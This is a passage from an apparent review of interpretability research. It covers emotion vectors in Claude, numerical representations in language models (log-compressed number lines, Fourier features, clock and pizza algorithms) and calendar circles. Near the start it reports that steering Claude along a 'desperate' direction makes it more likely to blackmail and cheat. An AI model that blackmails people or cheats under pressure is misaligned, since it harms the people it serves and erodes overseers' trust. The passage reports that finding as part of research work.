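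The stories are partly controlled for topic. Claude wrote about each of the 100 topics for all 171 emotions, so an eviction notice appears in calm stories as well as desperate ones. But the prompt allowed Claude to convey emotion through the situation, so it could have given the calm tenant savings and the desperate one none. A stricter test would keep every fact the same and change only how the character reacts, much as the photograph stories kept the outdated information and removed the belief.

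Even that test might not fully separate the two accounts. According to appraisal theory, which Goldenberg and Gross favour, emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, for example as new or beyond their control, and "few options left" is close to such an evaluation.

### What counts as an emotional function

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion does not need a body or conscious feeling. They require two functions: interpreting situations flexibly, and reorganising how the system processes information, as fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They think Claude partly meets the first requirement, but that its vectors look more like learned concepts than emotional states.

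One of their reasons is that human emotions vary in the brain from one occasion to the next, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent. The method guarantees this consistency, because averaging activations over 1,200 stories produces one vector per word, however much the activations vary from story to story. The vectors therefore cannot show whether fear has a single signature in Claude.

They also write that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow its attention. But Sahin and colleagues found with the false-belief stories that steering can change a transformer's attention. It would take an experiment to find out whether "afraid" narrows Claude's attention in anything like the way fear narrows a person's.

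The decision to look for emotions shaped all of these results. Sofroniew and colleagues started from emotion words, so their method could only return emotion vectors, and the principal components could only capture differences among emotions. They acknowledge that the same method would extract many other concepts, and that emotions need not be represented more strongly than hunger or soreness. A fairer comparison would be to build vectors for situations, such as running out of time, and for bodily states, such as exhaustion, and test which of them changes the blackmail rate most.

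Without that comparison, the experiments show only that a direction derived from stories about desperate people makes Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat. "Functional emotion" is a reasonable name for this, and Sofroniew and colleagues qualify it carefully, but it favours one explanation over others they did not test. They suggest monitoring for desperation and training models towards a balanced emotional profile, but this would be less useful if the model is responding mainly to the situation.

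## Numbers: the mental number line and Fourier features

Psychologists' theory of how people represent quantity, the mental number line, predicts a shape, as the circumplex does for emotions. Other researchers analyzed the internals of neural networks without using a theory of human number sense, and found that the networks represent numbers in a different shape. Numbers therefore allow a more direct comparison of theory-first and data-first work than the earlier cases do.

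### A compressed number line

Under Weber's law, which dates from 1834, the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is a fixed proportion of their size. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 120 could just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,200. The proportion, here 0.2, is called the Weber fraction. A related effect occurs with written numbers. In a 1967 experiment, people took longer to say which of two digits was larger when the digits were close in value.

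One explanation is that people place numbers on a mental line with logarithmic spacing, where equal ratios take up equal lengths, so 1 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 100. Young children and people with little schooling tend to place numbers this way, and schooling makes the spacing more even.

Efficient coding theory offers a reason for the logarithm. Suppose a system with limited capacity gives each number space in proportion to how often it occurs, and the number n occurs with frequency proportional to 1/n. The position of n on the line is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly as log n. Language models learn from text in which small numbers are much more common than large ones, though they don't have a brain's energy constraints.

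In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for this line in six language models. They used prompts such as "8=8, 95=95, 1004=1004, 103=" and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. They reduced the activations to one dimension with principal component analysis and measured how the gaps between successive powers of ten changed. The gaps would all be equal on a logarithmic line, whereas each would be ten times the one before on an evenly spaced line. In five models the numbers were nearly in order, and each gap was between 0.54 and 1.33 times the one before. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with the true order was only 0.41.

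The amount of compression depended on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues searched for directions related to the numbers' values, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. As a control, they also tested random letter strings that took up as many tokens as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, these strings gave almost the same result as the numbers, with an order correlation of 0.89 against 0.94 and a gap factor of 0.53 against 0.54. The "number line" in that model could therefore mostly reflect length. In GPT-2 Large, however, the letter strings were hardly in order, with an order correlation of 0.11.

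### A pre-registered test of Weber's law

For *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) registered his hypotheses and criteria before collecting data. He studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. He put each one in simple sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity".

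For every pair of numbers, he measured the distance between the model's activations and tested which of three rules predicted it best. The linear rule uses the difference between the numbers, so 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 90 and 100. The logarithmic rule uses their ratio, so 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 50 and 100. The third rule raises the numbers to a power before taking the difference, which allows for spacing between linear and logarithmic.

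The logarithmic rule fitted the measured distances better than the linear rule in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer (two models, three domains and the last 16 layers), with correlations from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear rule. The logarithmic rule also fitted better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and in the base version of Llama, so the pattern does not depend on assistant training. "Log-compressed" is a safer description than "logarithmic", because the power rule fitted durations better at 9 of Llama's last 16 layers, and Cacioli notes that other smooth compressions would produce similar correlations.

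The models' behaviour was much less consistent. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" was larger, Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2 per cent when it was three times the smaller. This gave a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. It also scored 50 per cent on pairs of ordinary digits because it favoured one answer position, so its result may reflect trouble with the question format.

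Both models performed at chance on time and distance (47 to 50 per cent correct), even though the geometry for these domains was also compressed. Cacioli presents this as geometry without competence, but the questions mixed units, so a model comparing "1 year" with "200 days" had to convert one of them first. His own check found that activations for the same amount in two different units were less similar than activations for two different amounts in one unit. The registered plan called for a repeat with a single unit if this happened, but he did not run it.

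The mixed units may also weaken the geometric result for time. A year is many times longer than a day, and a day many times longer than a minute, so a model that only separated the units and put them in the right order could appear to have a compressed time line. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) provides some evidence that models can combine a number with its unit. In preliminary experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, a probe recovered the difference between two metric lengths more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

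### Where the geometry has an effect

Cacioli also planned a causal test, but it used digit comparisons that the models almost always got right, so there was little room for an intervention to change the answers. The test failed its registered criterion. In a follow-up he labels exploratory, he switched to questions like the one about three dozen. He trained a probe to find a direction for the logarithm of a number, steered the model along it, and compared the effect with that of steering along random directions.

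| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 (early) | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (strongest geometry) | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 (early) | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (strongest geometry) | 2.3 times |

In Llama, steering had a specific effect where the geometry was fairly weak and almost no specific effect where the geometry was strongest. The contrast was much smaller in Mistral. Even at Llama's layer 5, steering changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points on average. For layer 23, the paper reports a change of 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 in the text. Only the 1.1 figure is consistent with the ratio of 1.2, given the random effect the paper reports.

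The steering direction is also uncertain. The probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. The later layers might use magnitude in a form that this direction did not capture. Still, the result, like the one for grammar in BERT, is a good reason not to assume that a model relies on a representation most where its geometry is clearest.

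### Circles in modular addition

The data-first work began with networks small enough to reverse-engineer completely. Their task was modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but could not add the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data.

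They examined its weights and activations with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. If an activation rises and falls regularly as the input number increases, the transform has a spike at that period. Only a few waves mattered, and the network used five of them to compute its answers.

For each wave, the network turns a number a into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs in the way these identities describe:

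cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to adding the two angles. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single wave, some wrong answers would score almost as highly. Adding the five waves makes the correct answer stand out, because it is the only answer where they all peak.

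The spikes were the first of several pieces of evidence. A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results with other network depths and prime numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

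Networks can have the same circles but use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention, so every input received the same weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the method above, which the paper calls the clock.

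The other method, the pizza, starts by averaging the two input points. If the points lie at angles A and B, their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle (A + B)/2. Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line, and the network can find the answer by identifying that line, much like finding which slice of pizza a topping is on.

The pizza method has a characteristic weakness. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot tell 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. More generally, the two methods predict different scores for an answer c:

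clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. Using several circles compensates for the weakness, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

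Attention explains much of the difference. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily. Other networks used more complicated methods or several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once. Finding circles is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, even in a one-layer network that only does addition.

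### From small networks to language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that language models use circles for ordinary addition, although it does not wrap around and so gave them no obvious reason to. Their main model was GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Among the waves with short periods, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

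These short waves identify remainders, such as whether the answer is even or what its last digit is. Longer waves give the answer's approximate size. Zhou and colleagues removed each kind from the outputs of the attention layers, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or both. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. The intact model's accuracy was 99.7 per cent.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
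|---|---|---|---|
| Long (approximate size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors also matched the explanation. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

The high-frequency Fourier features appear to come from pretraining, since GPT-2-XL did not develop them when trained on addition from scratch. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent when Zhou and colleagues gave it number vectors from a pretrained model and kept them fixed. This is strong evidence that the vectors contain something useful for addition.

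Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix fitted to the activations. With only one period, the point goes around a circle while the term a moves it steadily along, which traces a helix. With four periods, the shape is a generalised helix in more dimensions.

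The period-10 part of 6 + 8 shows how this could work. Each step of 1 turns the circle by 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 8 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The two identities give:

- cosine of the sum: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
- sine of the sum: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, which is four steps of 36, so the answer ends in 4, but it could be 4, 14 or 24. On the period-100 circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 6 and 8 add to 50.4 degrees, the position of 14. That circle need not be very precise, because 4 and 24 are each 36 degrees away from 14.

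To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix instead of the real activation for a. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the helix's effect. But principal components did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in ways the formula leaves out.

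Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock, mainly because a helix for a + b appears at the last token. This goes further than the evidence, because the pizza method also produces the cosine and sine of the sum, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that builds the helix for the sum, and that the clock may be one of several methods. The fit was weaker in Llama. Other researchers have argued that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, much as Othello-GPT seems to use heuristics to track its board.

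Other work supports the waves more than the clock. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that number vectors from eight models in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which partly explains the perfect match, but vectors for random word fragments agreed less well. They also steered wrong answers towards the wave pattern of the correct answer, which fixed up to 30 per cent of errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division. Because the steering supplied the correct answer, this shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that its absence caused the errors.

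### Spikes that a probe cannot use

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how much can be inferred from a Fourier spike about what a network has learned. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, including several that are not transformers. They also found them in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, and in a plain count of how often each number appears in a corpus. Because such a count cannot do arithmetic, the spikes alone do not show that a network can.

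They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division (for division by 10, its last digit) from its vector. The table gives the probes' scores, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, for models trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Source of the vectors | Spike at period 10 | Score for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network) | yes | 78 |
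| word2vec (fixed word vectors) | yes | 29 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | yes | about 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | yes | about 0 |

Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes "spectral convergence" and the readable remainders "geometric convergence". The LSTM's wave at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, even though a probe could not read the last digit from it.

To see why, we can sort the numbers from 0 to 999 into ten groups by last digit and average the vectors in each group. If the ten averages are the same, there is no wave at period 10 and a probe of the kind they used has nothing to learn from, so a spike is necessary. But averages can differ even when the groups overlap almost completely, just as two countries can differ in average height even though a person's height doesn't reveal their nationality. The spike reflects only the differences between the averages,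 not the spread within each group.

Fu and colleagues prove this with vectors of only one dimension. They place each number at

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

When A is 1 and B is 0.001, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 lie at 4, 4.001 and 4.002, and every number ending in 5 lies near 5. A probe can identify every last digit by cutting the line into ten pieces. If B is 20 instead, 4, 14 and 24 lie at 4, 24 and 44, next to 5, 15 and 25 at 5, 25 and 45. The last digits now repeat from 0 to 9 along the line, so ten pieces cannot separate them. For numbers up to 999, a linear probe can get at most 10.9 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although the averages of the ten last-digit groups are exactly as far apart as before.

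The paper criticises earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. This is a fair criticism of the spectral evidence, but both groups also found that performance fell when they removed the waves, which a mere by-product of token frequencies would not explain. The result also does not cast doubt on the finding that large pretrained models represent remainders. Fu and colleagues probed eight such models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and the scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were above 98 in all of them.

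### Do the two accounts conflict?

Logarithmic spacing and waves are compatible. Suppose a model places each number n at the point

(s log n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

where s sets the scale of the logarithmic part. The squared distance between m and n is then

s²(log m − log n)² + 4 sin²(π(m − n)/10)

The first term is logarithmic and depends on the ratio of the two numbers, while the second depends on their last digits. For 20 and 25, the second term is 4. For 20 and 30, it is 0, so only the first term is left.

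This matters for Cacioli's study because 16 of his 26 numbers, including every one above 15, are multiples of 10. In 121 of his 325 pairs, the numbers differ by a multiple of 10, so waves of period 2, 5 and 10 would have added nothing to the distance between them. He planned to test for waves only if his three rules fitted poorly. They fitted well, so he never ran the test, yet he reported that there was no evidence of periodic structure beyond what the rules explained. This is confirmation-driven overreach, because the study could detect compression but was poorly suited to detecting waves, and a good fit to the overall trend does not rule them out. Pre-registration did not prevent this, but it made the omitted tests easy to see.

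The data-first researchers missed something too, because they did not test whether the model spaces numbers logarithmically. Their helix includes a linear term in the number a, which implies even spacing. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component of the representations of 0 to 99 was close to a straight line, but the distance between two representations grew more slowly than the difference between the numbers. They took this as a sign that the model uses more than waves. The same distances had a clear period of 10, so compression and waves seem to occur together in at least this model. However, distances on circles also level off, which could account for some of this compression.

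Comparing pairs such as 12 and 15 with 92 and 95 could distinguish these explanations. Circles put the numbers in both pairs equally far apart, because both pairs differ by 3, while logarithmic spacing puts 12 and 15 further apart than 92 and 95. Including the pair 12 and 22 would test for the waves, since the period-10 circle puts 22 in the same place as 12, and the logarithm puts 22 further from 12 than 15 is. Running Cacioli's analysis on every whole number up to 999 would include all these comparisons.

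Psychology led researchers to ask how numbers are spaced and whether comparisons depend on ratios, neither of which the Fourier work had examined. But it gave them no reason to look for periods of 2, 5 and 10, which come from writing numbers in base 10. The causal evidence is stronger for these periodic features than for the number line, at least in addition. A model may have a use for both, since addition needs an exact last digit, while comparing two quantities often needs only their approximate size.

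### What the corpus supplies

Both patterns could come from the same text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in a web corpus and found that frequency fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. People also write round numbers more often than their neighbours, which adds regular peaks to the curve. The overall fall would favour compressed spacing, and the peaks would produce spikes in the Fourier spectrum. As with the valence of emotion words, much of the organisation that seems to be the model's own may already be in the language.

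Fu and colleagues tested this for the waves by replacing every number in the corpus with a random one, while preserving each number's overall frequency. Transformers trained on this text had the same spikes, but probes for the remainders performed at chance. The score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29 when they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated text, and from 85 to 45 when they prevented the model from relating any number to another. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce the spikes, but readable remainders depend on the nearby words and numbers.

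Models can also learn periodic features of numbers by training on arithmetic. When models were trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, probes could read the numbers' remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which makes the task partly modular. In base 15, probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. When every number fitted into one token, the results varied with the random seed and the probes stayed near chance. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no short-period waves in models trained on addition from scratch, since their numbers were also single tokens.

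The evidence on the logarithmic line is weaker because Cacioli did not change the corpus. The frequencies also do not fit the theory exactly. If a model gave each number space in proportion to its frequency, an exponent of −0.77 would put 100 just under halfway between 1 and 1,000, while a logarithmic line puts it two-thirds of the way along. Cacioli considers any exponent from −0.5 to −1.5 close enough, but the models' spacing was almost purely logarithmic, which is more compressed than this simple rule predicts. Nouns with matching frequencies did not show the same pattern, so the frequency of individual tokens probably does not fully explain it.

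The models trained on randomly replaced numbers are a direct test of whether frequencies are enough to produce a compressed number line. If the line disappears in these models, it must depend on context, perhaps because numbers of similar size tend to appear in similar sentences.

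## Weekday and month circles

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, so a model could find the month six months after August by moving halfway around a circle of twelve months. Researchers found such circles in 2024 and argued that models compute with them. In 2026, another group traced the calculation in one model and found that it adds ordinary numbers instead.

### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned whether every feature is a single direction. They thought some features might need two or more dimensions that cannot be separated. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the two coordinates depend on each other, since a point with x = 1 must have y = 0.

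Engels and colleagues reasoned that a circle could be detected in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), even though the dictionary contains only single directions. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but both would be active at almost every point, which SAE training penalises. The SAE should instead learn many directions spread around the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring directions would be similar, so grouping the dictionary by similarity should put them in the same cluster.

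Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of the clusters. Three showed circles with their items in the right order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear case. In the Mistral month circle, "winter" fell between December and January.

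Neither the SAE nor the clustering used any information about calendars or circles, so the search was data-first. The researchers chose which clusters to report by eye and describe looking for known shapes such as circles, so this step was less neutral. They also scored every GPT-2 cluster on how hard it was to split into simpler features, a measure that does not refer to circles. The cluster for days ranked 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th.

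### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the calculation.

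In the other two models, they tested whether the circle carries the starting day. They trained a linear probe to map the activations at a word such as "Monday" to the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

where a is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts. After this, only the position on the circle distinguished one day from another at that word. In early layers, the change affected the answer almost as much as overwriting the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day.

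The plane they found by clustering also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's logit an average of 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on labelled days. When they reused both at layer 6, the clustering plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the labelled probe left the two logits about equal.

This is good evidence that both models read the starting day or month from a circle. Engels and colleagues went further and called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. But changing the starting month changes the answer however the model adds, so these experiments could not show that it adds by rotating.

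Their evidence about the addition itself was a second circle representing the answer. It appeared at the final token in layer 25 of Mistral after they subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. They suggested that the model might use the clock or pizza method.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the model on months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and on plain sums such as "6+8=". For steps of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 per cent of month questions, 92 per cent of weekday questions and 97 per cent of hour questions.

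They began with the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, which any method would need. For each quantity, they trained a search for a few dimensions of the residual stream that could be swapped between prompts to change the model's answer in the expected way. For example, copying the starting-month dimensions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

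At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked in 93 per cent of cases for the starting month and 98 per cent for the number of months. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer worked in 85 per cent of cases. This MLP seems to combine the two inputs. The answers to weekday questions, hour questions and plain sums also became available at this MLP.

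Feucht and colleagues then looked for circles with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found a circle for the starting month at that month's word, but no reliable circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. This alone is weak evidence against an earlier circle, because the probe used only the five largest principal components. The answer circle in Mistral had also been hard to see in the largest components until Engels and colleagues removed other information.

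Swapping activations between plain sums and month questions is a much better test. When Feucht and colleagues patched layer 18 from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". The patch worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and similar patches for weekdays and hours worked at least 40 per cent of the time. When they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. If both kinds of answer count, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases. The patch never made the name of a month more likely.

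Two questions with the same answer show why this counts against rotation. "Two months after January" gives 1 + 2 = 3, and "three months after December" gives 12 + 3 = 15, but both answers are March. On a circle of twelve months, each step is 30 degrees, so 3 (90 degrees) and 15 (450 degrees) are the same point. If the model represented the sum only as that point, patching from either question should produce the same number. Instead, sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers.

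The model could also get the sum right but the month wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", it output the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases.

### The shared neurons

To find the parts that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output pointed strongly into the dimensions that held the answers to plain sums. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP's neurons. By the same criterion, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of the month and weekday neurons, and all but one of the hour neurons, were among the 28.

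The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, for steps of up to one cycle in the calendar and clock tasks.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in that MLP | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

Accuracy was still well above chance with the 28 neurons switched off, so other parts of the network must contribute. The experiments do not rule out a second method.

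The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The periods include all four that Kantamneni and Tegmark used to model ordinary addition, but not 7, 12 or 24. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

Feucht and colleagues could also steer the answers to month questions using probes trained only on plain sums, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering had little effect on some prompts. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

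The account fits weekdays less well than months. The patching results fit best if Monday was number 5, but steering worked best if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not work out how it turns 14 into "February", so the model could still use a circle in that step.

### Why there is a circle at all

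A model can learn a circle of months without doing any arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

Suppose a 12 × 12 table records how often each pair of months appears together, with the highest counts for neighbouring months and a smooth fall to the lowest for months half a year apart. The principal components of any such table are waves. The two largest give month m the coordinates

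(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which place the months in order around a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives the same circle from a more general theorem, which also covers musical chords.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle by applying principal component analysis directly to records of which month names appeared in passages of text. The circle also appeared in a simple autoencoder that they trained only to reconstruct which words a passage contained. Karkada and colleagues found that the geometry remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to an underlying variable that affects the word counts more broadly. For months, this variable is presumably the time of year, since words such as "Christmas" and "summer" also go with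 particular months.

So the text already contains the pattern, as with the valence of emotion words and the Fourier spikes in number frequencies. Finding a circle in a model is therefore very weak evidence about how the model calculates.

### What still stands

The circles themselves have replicated well. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

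The weekday circle also has a causal role late in the network. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through Llama-3.1-8B's layer 28 activations for the answers to weekday questions. Moving the activation along this curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. The model has already done the addition by layer 28, so this result is compatible with the model adding in base 10.

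Engels and colleagues' 2024 claim that the weekday circle represents time continuously has held up less well. The circle seems to represent seven separate days, with nothing meaningful in between. The claim rested on the observation that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation of Monday slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but stating the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by between one and two hours.

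Nobody has repeated the base-10 experiments on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the two models in which Engels and colleagues intervened. Gupta and colleagues re-tested Mistral's circle but did not examine how the model adds. Both models could plausibly add by the same method, since *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that both represent each digit of a number on its own circle. Llama 3 8B is also closely related to Llama-3.1-8B.

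However, the models' errors are a reason for caution. With steps of up to 24 months, Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was higher. This is consistent with a model that adds first and then converts the sum to a month, because a circle has no special starting month and so gives no reason for sums above 12 to be harder. In the earlier study, which stopped at 12 months, Llama 3 8B made one error in 144 month questions. Mistral missed 6 of the 66 questions with sums up to 12 and 13 of the 78 with higher sums, a much smaller gap, and 17 of its 19 wrong answers were one month too early. The two studies also used different prompts and scoring, so these figures do not show that the models add differently.

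### Where the wrong inference came from

The clustering of SAE features did not imply anything about arithmetic. The idea that a language model might add by rotation came from small networks trained only on modular addition, and Engels and colleagues say that earlier work on such networks inspired their calendar tasks. The circles were a data-first discovery, but the explanation was a theory applied afterwards, by analogy with other networks. Engels and colleagues suggested the clock and pizza methods only tentatively, in an appendix, but they overreached by treating evidence about how the models represent the starting month as evidence about the whole calculation.

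Data-first work is prone to this mistake because it can find a striking shape without explaining it, and the most familiar explanation may then seem to follow from the shape. *Successor Heads* (2023) had already used another unsupervised method to find features for the last digit of a number, including one shared by "2", "twelve" and "February". This suggested a rival explanation, that models number the months and reuse their mechanisms for base-10 numbers. Engels and colleagues cited that paper but did not test the idea.

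The correction also relied on theory. Feucht and colleagues specified in advance the quantities they were looking for, and proposed base-10 addition after the same layer turned out to matter for plain sums. Goodfire writes that they would not have found the mechanism without earlier research on Fourier features. The 2024 experiments lacked a test that would give different results for rotation and ordinary addition, such as whether the model distinguishes a sum of 3 from a sum of 15.

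## Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Researchers found these heads in networks small enough to take apart, as they also did with the algorithm for modular addition. They did not start from a theory of the mind, and the heads were compared with human memory in detail only later.

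### Taking apart a two-layer transformer

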